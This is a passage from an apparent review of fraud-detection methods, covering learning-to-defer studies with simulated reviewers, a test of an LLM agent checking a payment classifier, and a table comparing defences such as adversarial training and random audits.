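*FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset for testing such methods. It contains a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with decisions by 50 simulated reviewers. Each reviewer's chance of error depends on the details of the application and, for most, on the classifier's score. Some reviewers use only a few details, some rely heavily on the score, and some wrongly reject older customers more often. The researchers tried 300 scenarios with different teams, workloads and absences.

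The system declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next group to reviewers and accepted the rest. A missed fraud cost about 19 times as much as a wrong decline. The table shows each team's range of total costs across the main scenarios. The total cost with the classifier alone was 918.

| Team | Random assignment | Case by case, lowest predicted cost | Lowest predicted cost for the whole batch |
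|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Reviewers who lean on the score | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Reviewers who use few details | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |

With the mixed team, random assignment beat both learned methods in every setting. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few fraud cases to predict each reviewer's errors well. The learned methods mostly reduced wrong declines but missed more fraud. Optimising the whole batch helped when reviewers were easier to predict, but real reviewers may be at least as hard to predict as the mixed team.

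*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a later method that performed better. It trains one model on the whole team's decisions, so it needs only one reviewer's decision per case. An optimisation program then assigns cases within each reviewer's current capacity. With teams of nine simulated reviewers, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

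DeCCaF trains its classifier on all cases, including those that reviewers will probably decide. Some earlier methods let the classifier specialise in the cases it doesn't pass to reviewers. If reviewers were absent, that classifier would have to decide cases it had not learned to handle.

In both studies, the researchers at Feedzai and their colleagues simulated the reviewers and wrote the rules that determine their mistakes. These simulated reviewers don't tire, learn or react to being given only difficult cases. The results show that an assignment method can exploit predictable differences between reviewers, but not how large those differences are in a real team.

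Neither study included an attacker. If certain details of an order determined who reviewed it, a fraudster could try to steer orders towards the most lenient reviewer. Assigning some cases at random would make this harder and show whether the system's estimates of each reviewer's errors were still correct.

### When a language-model agent disagrees with the classifier

A business could also have a second system check uncertain cases and call in a person only when that system and the classifier disagree. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, from July 2026, tests this on simulated mobile payments. An agent built on the language model Llama 3.3 looked up each transaction's details, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict with written reasons.

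The test used 30 frauds and 30 legitimate payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, was right in 43 cases and the agent in 39. They disagreed on eight payments, all of which the classifier labeled "fraud" and the agent labeled "not fraud". The agent was right about two of them. In the other six cases, it would have released a fraud that the classifier had caught, and it gave a coherent explanation each time.

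The agent's results may look worse than they would in practice because half of the sample was fraudulent. In the full test data, only 184 of about 103,000 payments with intermediate scores were frauds. If the agent released a fifth of those frauds and a fifteenth of the legitimate payments, as in the sample, it would release about 37 frauds and 6,900 legitimate payments. Given the merchant's costs, this would save a lot of money, although a higher threshold might save as much without an agent. The estimate of 6,900 is uncertain because it is based on the release of only two of the 30 legitimate payments in the sample.

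The study's rule sent a case to a person if the classifier and the agent disagreed and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Two of the 60 cases met these conditions, and the agent was wrong on both, but the researcher wrote the rule after seeing all 60. For the other 58, the system used the agent's verdict and was right 67% of the time, less often than the classifier alone.

A disagreement rule can catch only errors that the classifier and the agent don't share. The published counts imply that both were wrong in 15 of the 60 cases, so 15 of the classifier's 17 errors passed without any disagreement. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about six (60 × 17/60 × 21/60). The study suggests the overlap is likely because all of the agent's evidence came from the same classifier and data.

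An attack would probably increase the overlap between the classifier's errors and the agent's. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of altered frauds and the agent misses 30%. If their errors were independent, 6% would get past both, but if the agent missed every fraud the classifier missed, 20% would. A fraudster who changes fields that both systems use pushes the share towards 20%. Orders that score below 0.2 would never reach the agent. The study did not test any of this.

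A newer language model might reason better about the evidence, but it would not have any more of it. A second check is more likely to catch evasion if it uses information the fraudster did not supply, such as what the cardholder says when called on a number the bank already had.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Decisions on altered frauds like those in training | Unreported in FraudBench | Clear gain on loans, smaller gains on two payment datasets, none on the card data |
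| Attack propagation | The same, with realistic derived fields | 4% to 7% of ordinary performance, plus slow training | One large test on real payments with simulated attacks |
| GAMER | Decisions when cheap fields are false | About 3% of F1 in one test, extra false alarms, less stable scores | Simulated attacks and one real attack, probably on balanced data |
| Random audits | Knowledge of missed fraud, and labels for retraining | 22 to 167 hours per 1,000 orders | Follows from sampling theory, if the audit finds the truth |
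| Learning to defer | Accuracy and capacity in the review queue | Records of each reviewer's decisions and their outcomes | Simulated reviewers, no attacker, mixed results |
| Agent and classifier disagreement | Flagged cases where the two systems make different errors | Running the agent, and frauds that it releases | 60 simulated cases, no attacker or human reviewer |

A payment firm that can make only one change to its classifier has the best reason to try attack propagation, because the test used real payments and measured the loss of performance on unaltered ones. GAMER may protect better against large alterations, but the firm should first measure its false alarms at the real fraud rate. Either method could send more legitimate orders to review. If the review team is already close to capacity, more alerts could expire before anyone reviews them, which could offset the classifier's gains.

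Learning to defer and the agent don't help with frauds that score low enough for automatic approval. A small random audit would include some of those frauds, and it is the only measure in the table that could reveal that another measure had stopped working.
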